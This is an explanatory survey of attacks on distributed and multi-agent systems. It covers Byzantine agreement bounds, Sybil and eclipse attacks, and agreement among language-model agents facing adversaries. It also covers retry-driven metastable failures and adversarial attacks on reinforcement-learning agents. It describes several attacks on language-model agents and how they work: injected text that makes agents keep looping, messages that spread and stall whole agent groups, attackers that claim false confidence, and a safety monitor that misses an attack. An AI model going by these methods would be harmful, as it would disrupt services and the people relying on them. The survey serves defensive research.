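With one commander, two lieutenants and one traitor, no procedure can guarantee both. Consider what Lieutenant 1 hears in two different situations.

| Traitor | Commander's order to Lieutenant 1 | Commander's order to Lieutenant 2 | What Lieutenant 2 reports to Lieutenant 1 |
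|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | attack | attack | "He told me to retreat" |
| Commander | attack | retreat | "He told me to retreat" |

Lieutenant 1 hears the same thing in both situations. He must attack in the first, where the commander is loyal, so he must also attack in the second. By the same argument with the lieutenants swapped, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. So in the second situation one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, and refer them to a rigorous proof in their earlier work.

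The same problem limits larger groups. Suppose a procedure let $3f$ generals cope with $f$ traitors. Three generals could use it, with each playing $f$ of the parts. One traitor among the three would control only $f$ parts, so the procedure would solve the three-general problem, which is impossible. A group therefore needs at least $3f+1$ members to withstand $f$ traitors, and Lamport and colleagues give an algorithm that works with exactly that number. Requiring only approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another, doesn't lower the bound.

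### Seven members

Seven members can withstand two traitors, since $3\times2+1=7$. In the algorithm, the commander sends his order to the six lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the others what he received, and they all pass on what they were told. Each lieutenant uses these second-hand reports to check what each of the others received, going with the majority. He then takes the majority of the six results, including the order he received from the commander, and retreats if there is a tie.

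Suppose the traitorous lieutenants always say "retreat". In the first and third rows below, a loyal commander orders an attack. In the second row, a traitorous commander tells three loyal lieutenants to attack and the other two to retreat.

| Traitors | Cross-check on a loyal colleague who was told to attack | Final count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lieutenants | 3 true reports, 2 false | 4 attack, 2 retreat | Loyal lieutenants attack, as ordered |
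| The commander and one lieutenant | 4 true reports, 1 false | 3 attack, 3 retreat | Loyal lieutenants all retreat |
| Three lieutenants | 2 true reports, 3 false | 1 attack, 5 retreat | Loyal lieutenants retreat against a loyal order |

With three traitors, the false reports prevail in every cross-check, and the traitors replace the commander's order with their own. A better algorithm wouldn't solve the problem, because three generals could simulate the seven, in groups of three, two and two.

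The second row is more worrying for anyone trying to prevent steering, because the two traitors can choose what the loyal lieutenants do, even though they can't make them disagree. If the traitorous lieutenant had consistently said "attack", the count would have been four to two and all the loyal lieutenants would have attacked. When the commander is a traitor, the algorithm guarantees only that loyal members make the same decision.

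Signatures remove the $3f+1$ limit. If nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, two lieutenants who hold conflicting orders signed by the commander know that he is the traitor, and both can apply the same fallback rule. Loyal members can then agree however many traitors there are. But a signature shows only who sent a message, and an agent that obeys a prompt injection still signs with its own valid key. Seven honest agents could also all agree to pay a fake invoice, because agreement does not make their input correct. Lamport and colleagues point out that if an input device supplies meaningless data, agreement only ensures that every processor uses the same meaningless data.

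### Fake members and isolated members

The bound depends on the number of members, so an attacker may try to get around it with a Sybil attack, joining under many identities. With $h$ honest members and $s$ fake ones, the bound requires $h+s\ge 3s+1$, or $s\le (h-1)/2$. A group with seven honest members can therefore withstand three fake ones but not four. If registering an agent costs almost nothing, an attacker can easily afford the fourth.

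Lamport and colleagues assume that a receiver always knows who sent a message, but knowing which account sent it doesn't show how many people control the accounts. Signatures don't show this either, because each fake identity can have its own key. Yang and colleagues therefore consider any security claim based on the fraction of malicious members incomplete unless the system defines who counts as a member. The problem is worse if agents can create other agents during a run, because one compromised member could then create enough agents to form a majority.

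An eclipse attack instead surrounds one honest member, so that everything it hears comes through the attacker. Four hostile members in a network of 1,000 are far below a third, but if they are the only neighbours of one honest member, they control everything it knows about the rest of the network. Lamport and colleagues note that no procedure can guarantee that a loyal commander's order reaches a lieutenant if traitors relay every message between them. Signatures prevent the traitors from altering the order, but not from withholding it.

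To reach agreement despite hostile members, a network needs enough separate routes for messages as well as enough honest members. Its *connectivity* is roughly the smallest number of members whose removal would split it. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) explains that $F$ hostile members can disrupt agreement if the connectivity is $2F$ or less. In many groups of language models, all messages pass through one coordinator, so an attacker who controls it can cut any member off from the others.

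### Averaging without the extremes

Groups of sensors or robots often agree on a number by repeatedly averaging their neighbours' values with their own. One hostile member can move such a group to any value by always reporting that value. Suppose four honest members start with 10, 12, 14 and 16, a fifth always reports 100, and all five can hear one another. After one round of plain averaging, the honest members all hold 30.4. After two rounds they hold about 44.3, and they keep moving towards 100.

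LeBlanc and colleagues add a filter that discards extreme values. Each member looks at the neighbours' values above its own and discards the highest $F$, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$. It does the same with the lowest values below its own, then averages what remains with its own value. With $F=1$, the first round becomes:

| Member's value | Neighbours' values it discards | New value |
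|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 13 |
| 12 | 10 and 100 | 14 |
| 14 | 10 and 100 | 14 |
| 16 | 10 and 100 | 14 |

The group settles at 14. The filter always keeps honest members within their original range as long as no member has more than $F$ hostile neighbours, because it discards any hostile value that is higher or lower than every honest one. The attacker can still shift the result within that range. If the fifth member always reports 10 instead of 100, the group settles at about 11.8.

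Staying within the range doesn't guarantee agreement, which also depends on who can hear whom. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight members in two groups of four. Each member hears everyone in its own group and two members of the other group. If one group starts at 20, the other starts at 30, and $F=2$, every member discards both values from the other group, and the groups stay at 20 and 30 forever, even without an attacker. The network's connectivity is 5, which would be enough to tolerate two hostile members if the honest ones could use information about the whole network.

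A network is *r*-robust if, for any two separate groups of members, at least one group contains a member with at least $r$ neighbours outside its own group. According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), filtered averaging works in a $(2F+1)$-robust network if no member has more than $F$ malicious neighbours. The five-member network is 3-robust, so it qualifies for $F=1$. The eight-member network would have to be 5-robust to qualify for $F=2$, but it isn't, because no member has more than two neighbours in the other group.

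LeBlanc and colleagues also prove an exact condition for networks with at most $F$ hostile members in total, provided each sends the same value to all its neighbours. The condition is that, for any two separate groups, either every member of one group has at least $F+1$ neighbours outside it, or the two groups together contain at least $F+1$ members who each have that many neighbours outside their own group. Without the second option, an attacker could take over the few members who link the groups and keep their values fixed.

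### Language models in Byzantine tasks

All these guarantees assume that honest members follow their algorithm whatever messages they receive. A language model has no fixed algorithm, and attackers can win over honest agents during a run, so $f$ can grow. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues therefore consider agents that talk in ordinary language to be outside the threat models of classical Byzantine protocols.

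*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether such agents can agree at all. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, exchanged proposals and reasons with all the others, and voted on when to stop. A run succeeded if at least two-thirds voted to stop within 50 rounds and every honest agent then held the same number, one that an honest agent had started with. Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without an attacker succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% for the larger model, Qwen3-14B, and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Merely telling the larger model's agents that there might be malicious members lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

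The experimenters then added between one and four attackers to eight honest agents running on the larger model. Agreement became much rarer, mostly because the groups ran out of time. They seldom stopped on an invalid result. This resembles the stalling in the Fischer, Lynch and Paterson theorem, but here messages always arrived on time, and the attackers caused the stalling through their proposals and votes. The stopping rule helped the attackers. When there were four of them, the eight honest agents made up exactly two-thirds of the group, so if the attackers refused to stop, one honest agent who wanted to continue could prevent a decision. The attackers were also told to prevent agreement, not to promote a particular number, so the experiment is weak evidence that attackers can't choose the outcome.

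*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested discarding extremes in a similar game. It used 15 honest agents running on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with some attackers pushing the numbers up and others pushing them down. The bound allows for up to seven attackers here, but the groups often failed with only two. The rates varied widely across several batches of ten runs at the same randomness setting. Groups with two attackers agreed 10% to 70% of the time, and groups with none agreed 60% to 90% of the time.

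When software removed the highest and lowest proposals before the agents saw them, agreement rose to about 100%. It stayed there when the software was set to handle six attackers but there were only four, two or none, and even when there were more attackers than the bound allows. This doesn't contradict the bound, which applies to the worst possible attackers. These attackers were easy to filter because they didn't know about the filter and aimed for extreme values. Anand and Pappas concede that an attacker who proposed numbers within the honest agents' range could evade the filter.

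Software can't sort most language model answers as it can numbers, so a defender needs another way to recognise bad ones. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, had agents report their confidence and gave confident answers more weight. They told the agents to assess themselves honestly, which an attacker has no reason to do. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, attacked this scheme with agents that gave poor answers and always claimed complete confidence. In one test on competition mathematics, four honest agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol faced three attackers. The honest agents solved every problem before the discussion and only 10% afterwards.

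Lee and colleagues propose an alternative in which each agent scores the answers it receives and discards up to $F$ of those it rates below its own. Under the same attack, the honest agents kept 93% accuracy on the mathematics test, though they would have done better without communicating at all. Three attackers among seven is more than the generals could withstand, but an agent can check a proof itself, while a lieutenant can check an order only by asking others. This defence may therefore help much less with questions such as whether a manager really approved a payment.

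Attackers can also target receivers' scores. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) uses separate evaluator agents and simulates dishonest ones that give full marks to the attackers' answers and zero to all others. Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of attacker, which replayed a weak model's answers. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) describes earlier attacks on groups of language models as mostly external or static. An insider that adapted its arguments to the other agents could be much harder to filter.

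### Seven copies of the same model

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) argues that the $3f+1$ rule is unsafe for language models because it assumes independent failures, while agents that share a model may all fail in the same way. The theorem itself doesn't assume independence, since it allows the $f$ traitors to collude perfectly. Independence matters when a designer chooses $f$ by arguing that more than $f$ failures are unlikely.

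Suppose a malicious document has a 10% chance of fooling each of seven agents. If the failures are independent, it fools three or more agents about 2.6% of the time. If the agents are so similar that they always fail together, it fools all seven 10% of the time. An attacker can also try many documents on a copy of the model before sending one. So seven copies of one model may offer little protection against a document that they all read. They still help against someone who steals the credentials of one or two agents, since sharing a model doesn't give that attacker control of the others.

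Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A designer who picks the best model from each company may therefore get models that share many of the same mistakes.

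*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate the models' similarity, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for any two models answering the same question. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises the related objection that models may agree more than chance predicts simply because some questions are hard for all of them.

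These studies also measure ordinary mistakes. To choose $f$ for a group under attack, a designer needs to know how often an input that fools one model also fools the others. Correlations between exam answers or forecasts are only indirect evidence of that.

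## Can a short attack leave a system stuck in a bad state?

Some systems stay broken long after a disturbance that lasted only seconds. Engineers call this a metastable failure, an overload that a feedback loop sustains after its trigger ends. By contrast, attackers who delay messages or control some members generally have to keep doing so for as long as they want the damage to last.

In *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes the classic version. A server falls behind after a short surge, and requests pile up in its queue. Clients give up waiting and resend their requests, which keeps the queue full. The server still works at full speed, but on requests whose senders no longer want an answer. Brooker calls this state "Up, but down. Working, but broken." He agrees with Bronson and colleagues, who named these failures in 2021, that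 the root cause is the loop of delays and retries rather than the trigger, since many different events could have started it.

### Load, capacity and triggers

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, turn this into a model with two quantities, the load $L$ that arrives each second and the capacity $C$ to deal with it. A trigger temporarily raises the load or lowers the capacity. If the load then exceeds the capacity, a feedback loop can multiply the load by up to $w_L$ and divide the capacity by up to $w_C$. Both factors grow with the length of the overload, up to maximum values $w_L^*$ and $w_C^*$. The model's dividing line is

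$$C_{\text{stable}}=\frac{C_{\text{norm}}}{w_L^*\,w_C^*},$$

where $C_{\text{norm}}$ is the normal capacity. A system whose normal load is below this line is in a *stable state* and recovers from any trigger once the trigger ends. Above the line it is in a *vulnerable state*. It works normally, but a bad enough trigger can tip it into a metastable failure.

The trigger has to be large enough to use up the spare capacity, and it has to last long enough for the loop to build up. The system is sure to recover if

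$$w_L(\Delta t)\,w_C(\Delta t)<\frac{C_{\text{norm}}}{L_{\text{norm}}},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of the overload and $L_{\text{norm}}$ the normal load. A server with a capacity of 100 and a load of 80, for example, recovers if the loop has made things less than 1.25 times worse by the time the trigger ends.

Huang and colleagues tested this on a MongoDB database with three copies. Clients waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. The researchers briefly took away most of the main server's processing power.

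| Processing power removed | Duration | Normal load (requests per second) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | recovers |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | stays down |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | recovers |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | recovers |

In the run that failed, clients were soon making about 20,000 attempts per second, of which only about 600 succeeded. The database was still down when the experiment ended several minutes later. An attacker outside the system probably couldn't predict the outcome when one second makes the difference. They wouldn't need to, because a trigger well above the threshold would be enough, as would a smaller one at a busy time of day.

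### A database behind a cache

The paper's simplest example is a database that can handle 300 requests per second. Its operator adds a cache, which stores copies of popular answers. If the cache answers 90% of requests, only a tenth reach the database, so the service can handle 3,000 requests per second. At that rate, the database has no spare capacity.

Suppose part of the cache fails and the share of requests it can answer (the hit rate $h$) drops. The database receives $3{,}000(1-h)$ requests per second. If every request times out and the application retries it twice, the load triples.

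| Hit rate | Requests reaching the database per second | With two retries each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | no retries needed |
| 80% | 600 | 1,800 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| 0% | 3,000 | 9,000 |

Repairing the cache doesn't end the overload. The application fills the cache with results from the database, but the overloaded database returns them only after the application's requests have timed out. The cache therefore stays nearly empty, and requests keep going to the database. This loop would continue even without retries, but retries make it worse.

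Losing the whole cache divides this service's capacity by 10, and two retries multiply the load by 3, so $C_{\text{stable}}=3{,}000/30=100$. The service is safe from every trigger only if it normally receives fewer than 100 requests per second, a thirtieth of what it was built to serve. Operators knowingly run systems above this threshold because staying below it would leave most of their capacity unused.

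Huang and colleagues built a similar service and deleted the most popular items from its cache. At low request rates, the service recovered even from a complete wipe. At higher rates, losing only part of the cache was enough to keep it down. They counted a service as stuck if it hadn't recovered within an hour, but they expect most caches to refill eventually because an occasional answer still arrives in time. A metastable failure can last far longer than its trigger, but the system can still leave it, so it isn't stable in Chandy and Lamport's sense.

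### What caused the known outages

Huang and colleagues also searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that fit the pattern, though some are less certain because the reports lacked detail. A case from inside Twitter brought the total to 22 failures at 11 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and AWS. Retries were the most common feedback loop and sustained more than half of the incidents. Outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and the longest, at IBM, about 73.5 hours.

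None of the triggers in the survey is an attack. About 45% were hidden bugs or engineers' mistakes, such as faulty configurations. Around 35% of the incidents involved a surge in load, and some of the reports don't explain where the surge came from, so a few could conceivably have been hostile. The survey establishes that large, professionally run services contain these loops, but because its evidence is about accidents, it gives little indication of how easily an outsider could set one off.

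In the model, however, a surge of a given size and length has the same effect whether it comes from a celebrity's baby photo or an attacker. An attacker can also time the surge for when the system has the least spare capacity, which an accident would do only by chance.

### Overloading a system on purpose

Researchers knew that attackers could exploit retries well before anyone spoke of metastable failures. Much of the internet's traffic uses TCP, a protocol that resends lost data. After heavy losses, a TCP sender waits for a timeout, normally at least one second, and then tries again with a single packet. In *Low-Rate TCP-Targeted Denial of Service Attacks*, Kuzmanovic and Knightly (2003) showed that short bursts of traffic can exploit this wait. One burst fills a router's queue just long enough to cause heavy losses. The next arrives as the senders try again and makes them time out again.

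If the minimum timeout is $m$ and the bursts come every $T$ seconds, the senders keep roughly this fraction of their normal throughput:

$$\rho(T)=\frac{\lceil m/T\rceil\,T-m}{\lceil m/T\rceil\,T}.$$

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With a one-second timeout, a burst every second leaves the senders with no throughput. A burst every 0.75 seconds uses a third more traffic but does less damage. The senders resume after one second and can transmit until the burst at 1.5 seconds, so they keep a third of their throughput.

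In an experiment over a wide-area network, an attacker sending an average of 909 kilobits per second cut the victim's throughput from 9.8 to 1.2 megabits per second. Defences that look for unusually heavy traffic may miss an attack with such a low average rate. Kuzmanovic and Knightly found that giving senders random timeouts helped only slightly. *Low Rate TCP Targeted DoS Attack Disrupts Internet Routing* (Zhang, 2007) later showed on a testbed that the same method can disrupt the connections internet routers use to exchange routes.

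An attacker can control when the failure happens with little effort, but the failure lasts only while they keep sending bursts. Once the bursts stop, the next attempt gets through and the senders recover.

*RetryGuard* (Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues, 2025) describes something closer to a metastable failure caused by an attacker. It studies cloud applications in which one service calls another, and reports that a few seconds of attack traffic can set off a retry storm that lasts minutes. The attacker's requests are still waiting when the attack ends, and the calling service keeps retrying them, so they compete with real customers' requests.

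Their most detailed measurements come from a simulated rise in ordinary traffic to an AWS application. Its database took nearly 20 minutes to add enough capacity, and meanwhile the average request took up to 2,000% longer than usual. When they repeated the experiment with retries off, the extra delay disappeared. AWS charges by running time, so the storm also raised the bill, and an attacker could use one to drain a victim's budget. But the storm ended once the database had scaled up, and it was far shorter than the worst accidents in the survey by Huang and colleagues.

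### Conversations that don't end

Language-model agents can get stuck without any overload if they keep answering each other. If each message gets a reply with probability $q$, a conversation between two agents lasts $1/(1-q)$ messages on average. That is 10 messages if $q=0.9$ and 1,000 if $q=0.999$. An attacker who makes the agents slightly more likely to reply can therefore make the conversation much longer.

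In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email, chat and long-term memory. Someone who didn't own either agent got two of them into an exchange that lasted at least nine days. This is a clear case of a short intervention with a lasting effect, but the exchange cost very little because it used only about 60,000 tokens. An earlier loop between agents in the same study had started by accident.

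In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to block whole groups of agents. The attacker sends one agent a message that makes it keep repeating the same useless response and pass the message on to its neighbours, so the attack continues without further action by the attacker. They ran ten trials of each setup in AutoGen and Camel, two popular frameworks for building groups of agents. The table gives the average share of agents blocked in groups of ten where all the agents could see one another's messages.

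| Model | AutoGen | Camel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30% | 36% |

All four models are now old. The weakest was the hardest to block, perhaps because it was worse at following the instruction to pass the message on. A simpler attack from earlier work did about as well as CORBA in groups of three. CORBA's advantage was clearest when agents could only talk to their neighbours, where it blocked 57% to 98% of them, compared with 32% to 82% for the simpler attack. Groups arranged around one central agent did worst, with over 90% of agents blocked after about four turns.

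Zhou and colleagues also had a language model monitor the agents' messages for danger, and it caught the attack less than a quarter of the time. This isn't very surprising, because the monitor's instructions focused on content like violence and pornography, which the messages didn't contain. The paper doesn't test a check for repeated messages or a limit on the number of turns, either of which might have stopped the attack much more easily.

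A single agent can also fail to stop. *LoopTrap* (2026) used injected text to make agents treat their task as unfinished. The eight agents tested took 3.57 times as many steps as normal on average, and 25 times as many in the worst case. The attack targets one agent, but in a group, other agents may be waiting for its result or receiving new requests from it at every step.

### Limits on retries and turns

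Limiting retries is the obvious remedy. With at most two retries, the load can't grow to more than three times its original size, but without a limit, no normal load is safe. Companies don't always set a limit. After an outage of the AWS database SimpleDB in 2014, engineers decided that its servers should keep retrying. About a year later, another AWS database, DynamoDB, failed in a similar way when its storage servers kept retrying. Even a limit doesn't rule out metastable failures, since the MongoDB clients that kept their database down had a limit of four.

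Clients can also wait longer after each failed attempt, which engineers call exponential backoff. Whether this works depends on whether the server can keep up with new requests. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude that backoff eliminates the retry storm in their model. The server there can handle 35 requests per step and receives 30 new ones after the surge, so any pause in the retries lets it catch up. Tavori and colleagues found that backoff only spread the retries out and made requests take longer, because in their cloud experiments new requests alone exceeded the capacity for many minutes.

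For that situation, Tavori and colleagues propose turning retries off whenever failures stay common for long enough. In their AWS test, this cut retries per request from 2.09 to 0.05, while the failure rate stayed at about 19%. But shortening the wait before retries are turned off raised the failure rate under normal load from 1.0% to 5.3%. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to have the server handle new requests before retries. Neither method stops the attacker's own requests, which also arrive as new ones, but both keep the system from adding to them.

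For language-model agents, the equivalent is a limit on turns. Most frameworks have one, but it only works if it covers the whole loop. Two agents limited to ten steps each per message can exchange messages forever if every new message resets the count. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops without an effective limit and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. In one, the program kept calling the model as long as its output included another web search request. An outsider who influenced the model's output, perhaps through a document, could keep such a loop running.

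Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed flaw, but the search only covered loops that are visible in the code. It would miss a loop in which two agents keep thanking each other. The search also found flaws that an attacker might use, not attacks that anyone has carried out.

### Getting a stuck system moving again

Once a system is stuck, operators usually have to turn requests away, which engineers call load shedding. They did so in over half of the incidents Huang and colleagues studied. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle 10 requests per second and normally receives 9.5. After a 200-second surge, the server's queue was still full 10 minutes later. Cutting incoming requests to 8 per second let it recover quickly.

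Other systems need much deeper cuts. To be sure of refilling its empty cache, the service in the earlier example would have to turn away more than 90% of its users, or about 97% if the application retries twice. At Twitter, requests kept failing even after operators reduced the load to its level before the trouble began, and the operators had to restart the service. Turning users away also helps the attacker, because those users lose service.

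A software circuit breaker temporarily stops all calls to a failing service, much as an exchange halts trading. This gives the service time to recover but also blocks new requests that it could have handled, so Tavori and colleagues block only retries. An attacker who can make enough calls fail might also trip the breaker deliberately, and the breaker would then cause an outage.

### Predicting which systems are vulnerable

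It would be better to find these loops before they cause an outage, but testing a real service under every combination of settings is impractical. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) start with a simple mathematical model that takes milliseconds to show which settings are likely to leave a system stuck in a bad state. They then test those settings in simulations, and finally on real servers.

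Their example is a server that handles 10 requests per second and normally receives 5. Clients wait five seconds for a response before retrying, up to five times. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests per second, the server recovers if its queue can hold at most 35 requests, but stays stuck if the queue can hold 150. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so every request times out before the server reaches it. A queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, which is within the five-second limit. An attacker could therefore exploit the longer queue, even though it turns fewer requests away.

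Alvaro and colleagues extend the method to predict how long recovery will take, and find that recovery time rises sharply once the queue is long enough for requests to time out. An attacker who knew the system's settings could use the same calculations to find the smallest surge that would leave it stuck.

Vulnerable loops can also form unnoticed between parts that each behave sensibly. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a failure at a large gaming company, where a manager program kept a minimum number of servers running. After some crashed, the others were too busy to report that they were working. The manager put them to sleep and woke replacements, but waking took longer than going to sleep, so the few remaining servers became even busier. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

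Farahbakhsh and colleagues redesigned the manager to delay the sleep commands until the replacements were awake. They proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that the new version recovers from any temporary wave of crashes. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who keeps causing new crashes, like the sender of the TCP bursts.

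## Can an attacker lead learning agents to a state chosen in advance?

An attacker who overloads a system has some control over when it fails, but little over what form the failure takes. The attacker may have more control over the form if the agents learned their behaviour from experience. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward based on the results. Over many attempts, it learns a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) that earns as much reward as possible.

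A learned policy can be safe without being secure. *The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving agent whose policy provably avoids collisions. An attacker who tampers with its sensor data can still make it crash. A reachable set contains the states that such tampering could lead to in principle, and experiments on learning agents test whether an attacker can find a way to reach them.

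### Choosing the moment

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to clearly separate when to attack an agent from where to lead it. The agents played Atari video games from screen images. The attacker changed each pixel by less than 1% of its range, in a pattern calculated to make the agent pick a different action.

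Earlier attackers disturbed every image, which wastes effort and makes detection more likely. In Pong, it hardly matters which way the paddle moves while the ball is far away. Lin and colleagues therefore measure how strongly the agent prefers its favourite action to its least favourite:

$$c(s)=\max_a \pi(s,a)-\min_a \pi(s,a),$$

where $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The attacker acts only when $c(s)$ reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ball is about to pass the paddle and the agent would move up with probability 0.90, stay with 0.08 and move down with 0.02. Then $c=0.88$. With the ball far away, the probabilities might be 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, so $c=0.03$. An attacker with a threshold of 0.5 would strike only in the first case.

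This "strategically timed" attack pushes the agent towards the action its policy ranks lowest. On average, disturbing about 25% of the time steps reduced the agents' reward as much as disturbing all of them. The attacker needs to know the agent's policy. The agents had learned with DQN and A3C, older methods from 2015 and 2016. More recent attacks target teams trained with newer methods such as QMIX and MAPPO.

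### Choosing the destination

Lin and colleagues' second attack, which they call "enchanting", tries to bring the agent to a particular state after a set number of steps. It repeats this cycle:

1. **Predict:** A model trained on game videos predicts the screen that would follow from any sequence of actions.
2. **Plan:** The attacker samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final screens are closest to the target, and samples again from similar sequences until it settles on one.
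3. **Perturb:** The attacker disturbs the current image so that the agent takes the first action in the plan.

The attacker then makes a new plan from wherever the agent has ended up, so one failed disturbance doesn't ruin the attempt.

To get targets, the researchers paused a game, took up to 120 random actions and saved the resulting screen. They then rewound the game and attacked. An attempt succeeded if the pixels of the final screen were within a fixed distance of the target's. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the success rate was over 70% in Pong, Ms. Pacman and Qbert. It was lower in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where several enemies behave randomly and the model predicted the future less accurately.

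This is evidence that an attacker can choose how an agent fails, but it has gaps. The targets were random screens, and probably few of them were disastrous for the agent. Two screens can also have nearly identical pixels but differ in something important, like the position of a small ball. Lin and colleagues don't report how often an undisturbed agent would have come equally close to the target, so it's unclear how much of the 70% was due to the attack.

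The trouble with random enemies suggests that this attack would be harder in a multi-agent system, where the attacker would also have to predict all the other agents. Trained teammates might be easier to predict than random enemies, at least for an attacker with copies of them. *RAT* (2024) later used human preferences to define the behaviour the attacker wants from the victim, but like the earlier attack, it considers a single victim with a fixed policy.

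### Attacking through behaviour alone

Attackers often can't directly change what another agent sees. A trader, for example, can place orders that show up in a rival's market data but can't edit the data. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied attackers who control only their own actions. In one of its games, a simulated humanoid robot tries to run past another to a finish line. A normal opponent stopped the runner 47% of the time, while one trained specifically against this runner stopped it 86% of the time. The specially trained opponent never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over.

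To find out why, the researchers hid the opponent's position from the runner. The runner then won 99% of its games against the adversary, although it did worse than before against a normal opponent. So the adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner saw. Not just any strange behaviour would have worked, since an opponent that just lay still won less than 1% of the time.

The same approach works against agents much more capable than these robots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. Their adversary won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The adversary lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. The adversary loses to amateurs, and training it took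 less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The researchers rewarded the adversary only for winning, so they didn't choose this blunder in advance. But once they had found it, they could produce it repeatedly, and human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. An attacker who can practise on a copy may therefore be able to discover which failures are possible and then choose one to cause.

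Any agent that watches other agents takes in information that those agents partly control, so this kind of attack is possible in groups of any size. But both experiments had only two players, and the victim had stopped learning. They don't show whether the victim's mistake would spread to a third agent, or whether a teammate would correct it.

### Shaping how another agent learns

If the victim is still learning, an attacker can try to influence what it learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) traces the idea to a 2018 paper by Foerster and colleagues and describes a recent version. With one other learner $j$, the shaper $i$ trains on

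$$A^i_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^i_k\Big)A^j_t$$

instead of on $A^i_t$ alone. Here $A^i_t$ is how much better the shaper's prospects are after the actions at time $t$ than it expected, and $A^j_t$ is the same for the other agent. The number $\gamma$ gives less weight to the distant past, and $\beta$ sets how much the shaper cares about influencing the other agent. If things have gone well for the shaper so far, the bracket is positive and the shaper learns to help the other agent. If they have gone badly, it learns to hurt it. The other agent gradually finds that it pays to treat the shaper well.

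A shaper can use this to encourage cooperation as well as to exploit others. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) tested shaping with language models that played simple repeated games and learned from the results. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, learners that started out more cooperative ended up worse off, and the shaper had to cooperate for longer with uncooperative learners before it could exploit them. In matching pennies, the learner's starting behaviour made no difference.

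Each of these language-model experiments had one shaper and one learner. The formula extends to larger groups by adding a term for each further agent, and *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies* describes it as workable with more than two agents. But this does not show that one hostile member could teach a large group to settle into a state of its choice. The method also does not work on agents whose developers have frozen their policies, because those agents no longer learn from rewards.

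### Which member of a team, and when

In a cooperating team, the attacker also has to choose which agents to disturb. Disturbing one may be enough to cause damage. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), disturbing what one of five units saw in the battle game StarCraft lowered the whole team's reward and win rate. The attacker in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) learns which agent to disturb at each step and which action to push it towards. But choosing targets well can't always make up for attacking only a few agents. The main attack in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks its targets deliberately, and it stayed strong when it hit at least half the team.

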